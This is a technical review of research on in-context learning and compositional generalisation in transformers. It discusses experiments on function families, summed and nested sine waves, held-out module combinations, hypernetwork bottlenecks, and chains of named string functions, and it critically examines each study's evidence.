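Wang and colleagues also cite a theorem from *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* about a single layer of linear attention trained on linear regression. The layer's expected error on any rule equals the best linear predictor's error plus a term that depends on the prompt. Wu, Wang and Yao conclude that transformers more generally construct a learning algorithm from their training data rather than follow an existing one, which is compatible with the theorem.

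Wang and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 linear functions, and found that training on more of them didn't improve performance on quadratic functions or small neural networks. They say this refutes Raventós and colleagues, who found that networks generalise once they have trained on enough tasks. But Raventós and colleagues tested new linear functions, so both results can be right. With enough linear training tasks, a network can learn to fit any linear function without getting better at quadratic ones.

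The resemblance to a fitted model may also depend on the inputs being familiar. Wang and colleagues changed the rule but drew the inputs from the same distribution as in training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that transformers trained on least-squares problems fail when the distribution of prompts shifts.

### Unfamiliar labels on a familiar rule

Language models can often classify text when nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar" replace the usual labels. This looks like learning a new task, because the model has probably never seen "foo" mean "positive". Wang and colleagues tested whether models can also learn new rules this way, or only new labels.

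In their main experiment, the labels came from a long numbered list of vectors. Each prompt had its own hidden weights $w$ and its own starting point $s$ in the list, and the label for an input $x$ was number

$$\lfloor 0.4\, w^\top x \rfloor + s ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $s$ is 100, inputs with $w^\top x$ equal to 6 and 7 both get label 102. Two such inputs may look nothing alike. To find an example that shares the query's label, a network therefore has to learn something about $w$ from the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this "predict-then-retrieve".

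Networks that had trained on a wider range of labels did better with labels they had never seen. When the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one at test time, a wider range of training labels made no difference, even though the query's label was very likely to appear in the prompt once it had about 50 examples. The networks could copy an unfamiliar label only if they could work out which example to copy it from.

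Wang and colleagues conclude that classifying with nonsense labels isn't real learning of a new task. That seems right for the rule, but the networks do more than match. No single example determines $w$, so a network that succeeds with new weights and new labels has to combine examples to identify which inputs count as similar, and it copies only in the last step. In a simpler version of the experiment, where the query's input appeared earlier in the prompt and copying was enough, training on more labels also produced more induction heads.

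Wang and colleagues ran a related test on Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model. They sampled 1,000 token vectors from its vocabulary, each a list of 4,096 numbers. A random linear rule assigned each vector to one of ten label tokens, using only the vector's first 30 numbers. With up to 1,000 examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. When the prompt repeated ten input–label pairs 20 times, so that the model could look up the answer, its accuracy was far higher. The older Llama-2-7B behaved the same way.

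A GPT-2 network learned a version of the classification task once it had trained on such rules, so the task isn't impossible. But the vectors in that version had only 20 numbers, whereas Llama had to find which 30 of 4,096 numbers mattered from fewer than 4,096 examples. Llama may have failed because that search was too hard, rather than because it can't learn new linear rules. Llama-3-8B is also a small model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

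Other researchers have found that large language models can learn various linear and nonlinear functions from a prompt. Wang and colleagues reply that similar functions may have appeared in the models' training text. This is possible but hard to check, so the networks trained from scratch provide stronger evidence.

### Choosing the family with the lowest error

When Wang and colleagues trained one network on all three families, it handled unfamiliar rules about as well as the best of the three single-family networks. These rules included square roots, cubes, a different type of neural network, and the sum of a linear and a quadratic function.

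The sum matters most because the network had trained on both parts. The rule has 40 weights, so 40 examples would normally determine it, and the prompts had up to 100. A network that could add the two families should have outperformed every network trained on only one. The mixed network did about as well as the best single-family network, which suggests that it fitted the examples as closely as possible using only one family.

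Wang and colleagues explain the choice with a theorem about linear tasks that come in clusters, each with its own typical weights and typical inputs. Let $\pi_\alpha$ be the share of cluster $\alpha$ in training and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ its weight in the prediction after the prompt. For any two clusters,

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w).$$

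Under mild conditions, $\Psi_w$ is non-negative when the typical weights of $\alpha$ fit the examples better than those of $\beta$. In long prompts, $\Psi_\mu$ is non-negative when the typical inputs of $\alpha$ are closer to those in the prompt. So the prediction shifts towards clusters that fit the examples and have similar inputs, even if no cluster contains the true rule. The researchers call the preference for clusters that fit better a "low-test-error preference", although the predictor can only use errors on the examples in the prompt.

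The theorem describes the best possible predictor for the training data, and the accompanying simulations calculate its formula instead of testing a transformer. Networks trained on many tasks can behave differently from this predictor, as Raventós and colleagues' networks did.

A language model showed a similar preference with ordinary text. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that could be classified by sentiment, subject or continent. A sentence about a chess championship in Russia, for example, is neutral, about sport and set in Europe. They used the same three nonsense labels for each criterion. With more examples, the model increasingly followed the criterion that the examples used.

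It did worse when it had to apply two operations in succession. In one test, the correct output was a familiar question's answer spelled backwards, such as the reversed French translation of an English word. Llama-3-8B more often skipped the translation and reversed the word in the query. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reversed words being more common in training text than reversed answers. Skipping a step is also easier, and the test can't separate these explanations.

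### Sums, products and nestings of waves

Training on single families may teach a network only to choose among them, since it never has to do anything else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested what happens when training includes a few combinations. Their basic functions were multiples of $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$ and $\cos 2x$, which they combined in three ways:

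- a weighted sum, such as $\phi_1 \sin x + \phi_2 \cos x$
- a product, such as $\phi_1 \sin x \times \phi_2 \cos x$
- a nesting, such as $\phi_1 \sin(\phi_2 \cos x)$

For sums, both networks trained on the same amount of data, which included the four basic waves. The comparison network's data also included $\sin 3x$, while the other network's included sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ with varying weights. For products and nestings, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on two or four different combinations.

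The table gives the mean squared error after 31 to 40 examples. The rows for sums and products exclude every combination that any of the networks was trained on, while the published averages include some of them. The row for nestings is the published average.

| Test functions | No combinations in training | One | Four | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.051 | 0.0017 | not tested | 0.139 |
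| Products | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| Nestings | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

(One of the published errors for products, 0.0284, appears to be a misprint for 0.00284, which is what the paper's own average requires. The table uses the corrected figure.)

Including one kind of sum in training cut the error on the other sums about thirtyfold. The network had never seen a cosine in a sum, but its error on $\cos x + \cos 2x$ was about an eighth of the comparison network's. On sums of all four waves, its error was 0.0007, compared with 0.18 for the comparison network.

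Task matching doesn't explain this, because the best Bayesian predictor for the training data would assign probability only to single waves and sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$. The network had apparently learned to fit several weights at once and could do so with waves it had seen only separately. This is recombination in the sense that the waves came from different training tasks, but linear regression on the four known curves would do the same.

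The comparison network had trained on all the same waves, so its failures show that training on the right components wasn't enough. But it did well on sums of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, where its error was only 0.0017 and it slightly outperformed the other network. Kwon and colleagues' transformer, trained on one cosine wave at a time, could also predict blends of these waves. Training on sums therefore isn't always necessary, and it isn't clear which differences between the experiments explain the different results.

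The results for products need more caution. The product $\sin x \cos x$ equals $\tfrac12 \sin 2x$, a multiple of a basic wave that every network had trained on. The comparison network's error was 0.00002 on $\sin 2x$ but 0.027 on the product of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, so the experiment probably differed in some way from its description. The benefit of training on products may still be real, but the sizes of the errors are hard to interpret.

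### Why nesting is hardest

Training on one or two nestings didn't reduce the average error, and training on four only halved it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the outer function receiving inputs with a different distribution from those in training. A sine wave on its own receives the values of $x$ that the researchers draw, but in $\phi_1\sin(\phi_2\cos x)$ it receives the outputs of the cosine.

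The weights also make nesting harder. In a sum, doubling a weight doubles that part of the output, so a network that has learned the component curves can find the weights by linear regression. In a product, the two weights multiply into a single weight that scales a fixed curve. But the inner weight of a nesting changes the curve's shape. At $x=0$, $\sin(\phi_2\cos x)$ is 1.00 when $\phi_2$ is 1.5 and 0.14 when $\phi_2$ is 3. The prompt also doesn't include the inner function's output, so the network can't fit the two functions separately.

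Transformers can, in principle, nest functions. In *Universality, Composition Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation All In-Context*, Hu, Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can carry out a composition when its prompt joins the prompts for the parts. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training finds such weights. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that in pretrained language models, examples of the separate parts can even reduce performance on the combined task.

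Breaking a nesting into steps could also help. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) consider a task that was absent from training, so a model that only selects among known tasks can't select it. The model may still be able to complete the task by following a plan made of familiar subtasks. They prove that the errors of the individual steps bound the final error, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. Their analysis assumes that somebody supplies the plan, whereas Zhang and colleagues' networks had no plan and had to predict the final output directly.

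Pretraining on text didn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 (trained it further) on functions such as $-|x|$ and $x^2$. The model could not learn nestings from the prompt after fine-tuning only on the separate functions, but once fine-tuned on a few nestings, it could learn others. The evidence is a set of fitted curves, without the average errors reported for the smaller networks.

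They found the same pattern, in a weaker form, when they trained LLaMA-2 models to call software tools. A model trained on requests that needed several tools got 29.0 per cent of such requests right, compared with 24.1 per cent for a model trained only on single-tool requests. Adding sixteen multi-tool examples to the prompt raised these figures to 32.0 and 26.3 per cent, so most of the advantage was already present without examples in the prompt.

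Training on sentences that mixed English and German helped a model with a new kind of mixed-language translation, but the model was worse at ordinary German-to-English translation than one trained specifically for it.

### Do transformers learn "meta-skills"?

Fan, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Meta-Skills for Task Generalization in In-Context Learning*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion than Yadlowsky's earlier paper. They treat the ability to learn one class of functions from a prompt as a skill, and propose that transformers also learn "meta-skills", higher-level skills for building new skills by composition. In their experiments, transformers learned function classes absent from training. They also handled compositions with a number of skills that they had not met before.

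Fan and colleagues argue that such generalisation can't occur without meta-skills. This claim is too strong unless they can rule out simpler methods. For example, a network that learns to fit weights to a set of known curves can handle a new class of sums without any general ability to compose functions.

Some unfamiliar shapes don't require composition. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) trained a network on points from the outline and eyes of a drawn face, but not from its smiling mouth. When the prompt contained points from the mouth, the network could produce new points along it. Choosing points near the ones in the prompt could give much the same result, so this success is compatible with example matching.

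The optimistic and pessimistic findings mostly don't conflict, because the networks were trained differently. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained their networks on separate families of functions, as did Wang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with their comparison networks. Fan and colleagues tested compositions with a new *number* of skills, which implies that training already included some compositions. Their design is therefore closer to that of Zhang and colleagues' other networks, which also generalised from some combinations to others.

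The tests also differ in how far they depart from training. Goddard and colleagues changed only the weights of linear functions, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether networks trained only on linear functions could learn quadratic ones. *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) derives a measure of how useful the training tasks are for a given set of test tasks. The measure predicts the performance of both transformers and a simpler model, but it was derived for linear regression, so it doesn't extend to quadratic functions or nestings.

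Such a scale would have to account for operations as well as functions. A sum of $\cos x$ and $\cos 2x$ shares no component with a sum of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$, yet training on the sine sums made the cosine sums much easier. A skill of composition in Fan and colleagues' sense should also carry over from one operation to another, so that training on sums would help with products or nestings. Zhang and colleagues trained each network on the operation they later tested it on, so their results show only that an operation can carry over to new components.

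## Held-out combinations of modules: knowing the task but failing to carry it out

Sums of waves are an imperfect test of recombination, because a network can solve them by linear regression on the waves it already knows. *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by combining the weights of small neural networks instead of their outputs.

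They built their tasks from six modules. Each module $\theta_m$ is a complete set of first-layer weights for a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units (the intermediate numbers between input and output). A task has a hidden list of module weights $z$, which defines its network:

$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m\,\theta_m, \qquad y = a^\top \sigma(W(z)\,x).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smooth bend that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The output weights $a$ are the same in every task. (The researchers also rescale $W$ to a standard size, which the formula leaves out.)

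Each task used exactly two of the six modules, with weights between 0.5 and 1. Kobayashi and colleagues trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs and held out 1+4, 2+5 and 3+6, so every module occurred in four training pairs. The transformer's prompt contained only inputs and outputs, not $z$.

A version with three modules shows what the held-out pairs require. Suppose the network has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one hidden unit with a sharp bend, $\max(0,\cdot)$. Module 1 contributes $2a$, module 2 contributes $b$, and module 3 contributes $-3c$. With all module weights set to 1, the tasks are:

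| Modules | Task | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 1+2 | max(0, 2a + b) | Training |
| 2+3 | max(0, b − 3c) | Training |
| 1+3 | max(0, 2a − 3c) | Testing |

For $a=2$ and $c=1$, the correct answer to the held-out task is max(0, 4 − 3) = 1. A network that ran the two modules separately and added their outputs would return max(0, 4) + max(0, −3) = 4. To get 1, a network has to add the weights before taking the maximum.

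A transformer could solve the held-out pairs by recombining modules. It could also use a general procedure that fits any small network to the examples, but that would be much harder, because $W$ has 256 entries and a task's $z$ has only two nonzero entries.

### The module weights are readable, but the answers are wrong

The standard transformer fitted the trained pairs fairly well but failed on the held-out ones. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failure, because Kobayashi and colleagues chose the settings that did best on held-out pairs. They tried networks with one to six layers, and the chosen network had two.

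They then trained a linear probe to predict $z$ from the transformer's internal activity, using only tasks from the trained pairs. The probe also recovered $z$ on the held-out pairs, so the activity contained the right module weights even for tasks the transformer got wrong. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the transformer can infer a new task but can't use what it has inferred.

The probe result is weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because a very simple statistic of the prompt also reveals $z$. The GELU of a number $u$ equals $u/2$ plus a part that is the same for $u$ and $-u$. The inputs in these experiments are as likely to be negative as positive, so if we multiply each output by its input and average over many examples, the second part cancels:

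$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, W(z)^\top a \;=\; \tfrac12 \sum_m z_m\,(\theta_m^\top a).$$

Each $\theta_m^\top a$ is a fixed list of 16 numbers. Six such lists drawn at random are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe could recover $z$ from this average, apart from the effect of rescaling $W$. Linear attention computes the same total when it does linear regression.

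A transformer could therefore pass the probe test without representing modules. It might fit the linear part of each task and add corrections learned separately for each trained pair. This would explain both why the probe can recover $z$ and why the transformer fails on new pairs, but Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

### A separate network for carrying out the task

In a second design, the transformer read the examples and had to compress them into six numbers. A hypernetwork (a network that generates weights for another network) used these numbers to form a weighted sum of six learned modules. The result was a small network with one hidden layer, which took the query and returned the answer. The query could not attend to the examples, so this design rules out example matching.

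The researchers trained the whole system only on answers, without showing it the true $z$ or the true modules. It solved the held-out pairs and fitted the trained pairs better than the standard transformer did.

They attribute the success to separating task inference from task execution. But the second half of their system has the same form as the process that generated the data, with a weighted sum of modules and one hidden layer, so the comparison can't show whether the separation alone would have helped.

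### Two controls

Kobayashi and colleagues ran two further tests to find out whether each design had discovered the modules.

One test used a task network with random weights instead of weights built from the six modules. The hypernetwork version failed completely, as expected, because it can only recombine the six modules, and their weighted sums cover just 6 of the 256 dimensions of $W$. The standard transformer had modest success, so whatever it had learned was not specific to the modules. A linear fit would also have modest success, because all these networks have a linear part.

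The other test changed which modules met during training. Both training sets had six pairs, and each module occurred in two of them:

| Training set | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Connected | 1+2, 2+3, 3+4, 4+5, 5+6, 6+1 |
| Disconnected | 1+2, 2+3, 1+3, 4+5, 5+6, 4+6 |

In the disconnected set, modules 1 to 3 never occur with modules 4 to 6. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) showed why this separation matters for a learner that works with modules.

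To illustrate their reasoning with the three-module example, suppose training includes modules 1 and 2 together but module 3 only on its own. A learner that adds the outputs of two hidden units could put modules 1 and 2 in the first unit and module 3 in the second, and it would get every training task right. But for modules 1 and 3 together it would return max(0, 2a) + max(0, −3c), which for the input above is 4 instead of the correct 1. Training on modules 2 and 3 together as well would prevent this error, because module 3 would have to share a unit with module 2, which already shares one with module 1.

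Schug and colleagues proved that a hypernetwork that fits the training tasks perfectly can solve every combination of modules, provided that every module occurs in training and no group of modules is cut off from the rest. The number of training tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof assumes unlimited data for each task and a learner with exactly as many modules and hidden units as the process that generated the tasks. In practice, a little extra capacity helped their hypernetworks learn, but a lot made them worse at new combinations.

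The networks in these experiments adapted to each task by gradient descent on some of their parameters, not by in-context learning. Hypernetworks succeeded on held-out combinations of modules, while two widely used methods without a modular design failed. But the hypernetworks became less accurate when a task combined more modules than any training task had.

In Kobayashi and colleagues' test, the disconnected training set severely reduced the hypernetwork version's accuracy on held-out pairs but barely changed the standard transformer's. They take this as further evidence that the standard transformer never found the modular structure. This evidence is weaker than the random-weights test, because the standard transformer was already failing on held-out pairs and had little accuracy to lose.

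### A transformer could represent the solution

Kobayashi and colleagues also show that a transformer can carry out these tasks if someone sets its weights by hand. Their construction has one position that holds the input $x$ and another that holds $z$:

1. The attention layer has one head for each module. Head $m$ multiplies $x$ by $\theta_m$.
2. The attention score of head $m$ is $z_m$, so the head adds $z_m\theta_m x$ to the second position. Together the heads produce $W(z)x$.
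3. The feed-forward layer applies the bend $\sigma$ and the output weights $a$.

In the three-module example, with $a=2$, $c=1$ and modules 1 and 3 switched on, the heads contribute 4, 0 and −3. Their sum is 1, and the bend leaves it unchanged.

So a lack of expressive power in transformers as such doesn't explain the failure. But the construction covers only the second half of the problem, because it starts with $z$ already in place. It also uses linear attention and six heads in one layer, whereas the trained transformers used softmax attention with at most four heads per layer. They could have spread the work over several layers or done some of it in their feed-forward layers, but the construction doesn't show that a network of their size could do the whole task.

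Training sometimes seems to find solutions of this kind. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* points out that ordinary multi-head attention already works like a hypernetwork. The heads' scores for a pair of positions form a short code that determines which operation the layer applies. In the transformers the paper examines, this code predicts which subtasks the network performs on combinations it has never seen.

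### Does inferring the task help?

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested whether a bottleneck helps on a wider range of tasks. They suspected that standard transformers generalise poorly because they compare the query with the examples instead of working out the hidden task. So they built a version in which one transformer had to summarise the examples in a fixed-size vector, and a second network, either another transformer or a plain feed-forward network, had to answer the query from that summary. This version had about as many parameters in total as the standard transformer.

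The bottleneck gave no clear advantage. All the designs did well on tasks like those in training, and the standard transformer was usually slightly better. Mittal and colleagues also tested regression and classification with queries drawn from a distribution three times as wide as in training. Every design did much worse on regression, though the standard transformer's performance dropped a little less than the others', and all of them still did fairly well on classification.

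Yet a linear probe could recover the hidden task variable from the summary in most of the tasks, except where the examples made that variable hard to determine. Giving the network an extra training signal to predict the variable barely helped.

Mittal and colleagues then replaced the second network with the correct formula. For linear regression, this meant converting the summary into a slope and multiplying the slope by the query. This change greatly improved performance on the wider queries. In the simplest of these tasks, $y = zx$ and each quantity is a single number, so the second network only had to multiply two numbers. It had not learned to do so outside its training range.

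The correct formula didn't help when the hidden task was a neural network. That network had 2 inputs and 64 hidden units, so the first half of the system had to infer at least 192 weights from the examples, whereas six numbers were enough in Kobayashi and colleagues' tasks. Mittal and colleagues suggest that inferring the weights was too difficult.

Both papers report that networks can often extract a task's hidden variable without learning to apply it correctly to new cases. They differ on whether a bottleneck fixes this, probably mostly because of the form of the network that follows it. Kobayashi and colleagues' hypernetwork had the right form built in, as did Mittal and colleagues' successful version. A bottleneck followed by a general-purpose network didn't help.

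The papers also tested different things. Wider queries change the inputs, whereas a held-out pair of modules changes the task. Mittal and colleagues did test new combinations in three other settings:

- **Raven's matrices**, a puzzle from intelligence tests in which the attributes of shapes change from panel to panel according to hidden rules
- **Alchemy**, a game in which potions transform stones
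- **Gene targeting**, in which the model predicts a cell's gene activity after researchers have switched off one or two genes

Both the standard transformer and the versions with a bottleneck handled new combinations fairly well in all three, so Kobayashi and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every task made of parts.

In Alchemy and Raven's matrices, a network may be able to handle the parts one at a time. Each potion in Alchemy changes only one property of a stone, and each attribute in Raven's matrices can follow its own rule. Kobayashi and colleagues' modules are harder to separate because they mix inside every hidden unit. Alchemy training also covered far more combinations, 67,424 out of 167,424.

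The bottleneck did make the models easier to study. In Alchemy, Mittal and colleagues replaced the part of the summary that encoded one component of the hidden task, such as the effects of the potions. The model's answers changed as they should for the new task, which is better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe can give. The researchers could not find a similar way to control the standard transformer.

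### More modules and more combinations

Kobayashi and colleagues' training set had only 12 combinations of modules, so their transformer may have failed because it saw too few. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained networks on many more combinations in the same kind of task, using 8 to 32 modules with up to six or seven per task. They varied the size of the networks and the share of combinations held out, which ranged from 12.5 to 99 per cent or more.

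Most of these networks were multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of ordinary layers without attention. The networks got better at held-out combinations as they were trained on more combinations. The number of combinations they needed grew more slowly than the total number available. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, although a larger network can memorise more.

A theorem in the paper offers a possible reason. With six modules per task, going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of combinations from 8,008 to 906,192. A network that memorised each combination would have to grow accordingly. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network that uses the modular structure needs neurons only in proportion to the number of modules. Training may therefore come to favour the modular solution because it is so much smaller, though the theorem doesn't establish that training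 will find it.

The relevance of these results to in-context learning depends on how the networks received the task. In most of the experiments, the input included $z$ itself or a direct encoding of it, such as an instruction that named the modules. In one version, the perceptrons had to infer the task from examples instead. With 16 modules and up to three per task, they reached an $R^2$ of 0.97 on held-out tasks, where 1 is perfect, compared with 1.00 when they received $z$ directly.

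Redhardt and colleagues also trained transformers, which needed fewer training combinations than the perceptrons. But they gave the transformers $z$ directly, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn to carry out new combinations when it doesn't have to infer them. It doesn't show that a transformer can learn to infer and carry out such tasks together, and inference is the step that seemed to fail in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment.

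Scale also didn't make up for poor coverage of the modules. Performance dropped when one module never occurred in training, and when the modules were split into two groups and training never combined modules from different groups. It also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. The paper's first version had the bolder title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later wording fits these results better. In computer vision, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) similarly found that the diversity of the training data mattered, not just its amount.

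The harm from disconnected groups suggests that the perceptrons had learned something about the modules. Kobayashi and colleagues' standard transformer showed no such sensitivity.

In Redhardt and colleagues' networks, the better a linear probe could recover $z$ on held-out tasks, the better the network performed on them. Some networks failed even when given $z$ directly, and the probe had trouble recovering it from their later layers. In Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, a probe could recover $z$ but performance was poor. A recoverable $z$ may therefore be necessary for success on these tasks, but it isn't sufficient.

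The best evidence that scale helps transformers infer and execute new combinations comes from a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, which represents each panel as a list of whole numbers. The model must infer the rules from eight panels and predict the ninth. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* reports that larger transformers with more training data can solve combinations of rules that were absent from training. *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (2025) changes the attention mechanism to help rules transfer on the same puzzles. No published experiment seems to scale up Kobayashi and colleagues' tasks for transformers that must infer $z$ from examples.

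## Chains of named functions: when an unseen combination is not a new task

Redhardt and colleagues gave their transformers the module weights directly, so those networks had nothing to infer. Other experiments do much the same with names. The prompt lists the functions to apply and then gives the input:

sort, shift: planet →

Here "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. The prompt contains no examples and there is no hidden rule to infer, so this isn't in-context learning in the usual sense. It is relevant because it shows that a test of composition can mislead when a chain of functions that never occurred in training computes the same thing as a chain that did. A network can then get the new chain right without composing anything.

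### From a hundred chains to three thousand

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on chains of five functions. The input was a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each function was a bijection, which replaced every symbol using a one-to-one lookup table. Each position in the chain had its own four functions plus the identity, which changes nothing, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

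Some networks learned to write out the string after every function. After training on only 30 to 100 chains, they were almost perfect on all 3,125. Training on the functions one at a time, with the identity in every other position, was not enough to reach this accuracy.

Other networks had to give the final string directly, and these failed on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues suggest this is because a network that answers directly has to apply all the functions in a single pass through its layers. If it computes F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can do F then G, but G then F would require a second copy of each. This can't fully explain the failure, because each function in this test always had the same position in the chain. The researchers also prove that a transformer with as many layers as functions can solve the task, so training must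 have failed to find a solution that exists.

When the networks write out the steps, each step applies one named function to a string already in the context. In a one-layer network, attention went to the name of the current function and to the symbol to be changed. Measurements on deeper networks suggest that the feed-forward layers then looked up the replacement.

In a second version, all five positions shared the same four functions. This also gives 3,125 chains, but only 1,365 different functions. To see why, delete every identity from a chain. What remains is a sequence of zero to five of the four functions, and there are

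$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$$

such sequences. More than half of the chains therefore duplicate another one. The duplicates don't explain the success of the step-by-step networks, since 100 training chains cover at most 100 of the 1,365 functions. But they do show that counting unseen chains can exaggerate how many new tasks a network has solved.

### Composition equivalence

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) focus on such duplicates in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Under their definition of *composition equivalence*, two chains $F$ and $F'$ are equivalent over a set of inputs $S$ if $F(x) = F'(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$.

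Take "sort, shift" and "shift, sort":

| Input | Sort, then shift | Shift, then sort |
|---|---|---|
| planet | aelnpt → bfmoqu | qmbofu → bfmoqu |
| zephyr | ehpryz → fiqsza | afqizs → afiqsz |

The chains "sort, shift" and "shift, sort" give the same result for "planet" but not for "zephyr", because shifting turns z into a. They agree on every string without a z. The experiments use strings of six different letters drawn at random, and 20/26 of these, or 77 per cent, have no z. A network that had learned "sort, shift" as a single operation would therefore get 77 per cent on the unseen chain "shift, sort", even if it couldn't sort or shift separately.

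Pruthi and colleagues trained small three-layer transformers on chains of two to six functions. They used a random 80 per cent of the chains for training and tested on the rest, counting an answer as correct only if the whole string was right. One set of functions was six random bijections on the alphabet, which produced no equivalent chains. With this set, the networks that answered directly scored exactly 0 per cent on unseen chains of every length, although they scored 90 to 100 per cent when applying the training chains to new strings.

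The researchers then padded the same chains to a length of seven with identities, and the direct networks became almost perfect. This proves little, because almost every test chain has an equivalent in training. Six functions and one identity can form 5,040 chains, but the identity can go in any of seven places without changing the result, so each chain has seven equivalent versions, including itself. If one version is in the test, the chance that a random 80/20 split also keeps the other six out of training is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. In practice the networks needed to see at least four or five versions, and about 90 per cent of test chains have at least four in training.

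This also affects how to read Ramesh and colleagues' results for direct answers, which were poor but not close to zero. Pruthi and colleagues think the published averages include chains from training. If so, a network that had only memorised its 2,000 training chains would score at least 64 per cent.

### Approximate equivalents and the choice of threshold

The other set of functions consisted of sort, shift, a filter that keeps only vowels, a function that returns the most frequent letter, and two ways of joining strings. These produce many chains that agree on some inputs and differ on others. Pruthi and colleagues compared every pair of six-function chains on 1,000 random inputs and linked any two that agreed on more than 1 per cent of them. They put chains in the same equivalence class if they were linked directly or through other chains. They then varied the share of test chains whose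 class also occurred in training.

The direct networks scored 0.4 per cent when no test chains shared a class with a training chain, 10 per cent when half did, 45 per cent when 70 per cent did, and roughly 80 per cent when all did. Pruthi and colleagues found the same effect when they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a pretrained language model.

The result depends heavily on how much agreement counts as equivalence:

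| Agreement needed to link two chains | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

In the bottom row, a test chain may agree with a training chain on 90 per cent of inputs and still count as new, so the high accuracy without shared classes comes partly from near-duplicates. Someone who removed only exact duplicates from such a test would probably conclude that the networks compose well.

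The low accuracy in the top row may have a second cause. The chains in a class often end with the same pair of functions, so holding out whole classes can also remove certain endings from training. The bijection experiment is cleaner evidence because it used a random split, which avoids this problem.

Ramesh and colleagues found an exception to Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that networks that answer directly can't generalise to chains that compute a new function. They trained such networks on chains that combined one of 25 bijections with one of 25 permutations, which rearrange the positions in a string. After training on 250 of the 625 combinations, the networks could do all of them, although each combination computes a different function. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this works because a bijection changes only what the symbols are and a permutation changes only where they go,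 so a network may be able to learn the two separately and apply them together in one pass.

### Module coverage

Networks that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect on unseen chains of the same length as in training, with or without equivalents. They were limited by *module coverage*, the extent to which each function appears in training in the same positions and next to the same neighbours as in the test.

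Pruthi and colleagues measure a shift in coverage by comparing how often each function occupies each position:

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

where $k$ is the length of the chain, $T_j$ is the function in position $j$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two functions share the first position equally often in training and in the test, that position contributes nothing. If one of them comes first in 90 per cent of training chains but 10 per cent of test chains, the divergence for that position is 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76. If a function comes first in the test but never did in training, the divergence is infinite. Connected support, the requirement that no group of modules be cut off from the others in training, concerns only extreme gaps of this kind. $D_{\text{pos}}$ also registers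 milder ones.

As this measure grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step networks. Part of the fall on the string functions occurred because biased sampling also leaves fewer different chains in training. When the researchers controlled for this, the effect of coverage became smaller but didn't disappear. On the bijections, changing which functions were neighbours did little harm until some pairs were missing altogether. Step-by-step networks also got worse on chains much shorter or longer than those in training, where the positions of the functions and the identities had changed.

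*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports a similar result for small transformers that follow composed commands. Their accuracy on new combinations drops sharply once training coverage falls below a certain level, while network depth has little effect.

Equivalence can also hide mistakes in networks that write out their steps. On the string functions, these networks got the final answer right more often than the steps, so they must sometimes have reached it by a shortcut. On the bijections, where no shortcut exists, the scores for steps and final answers were identical.

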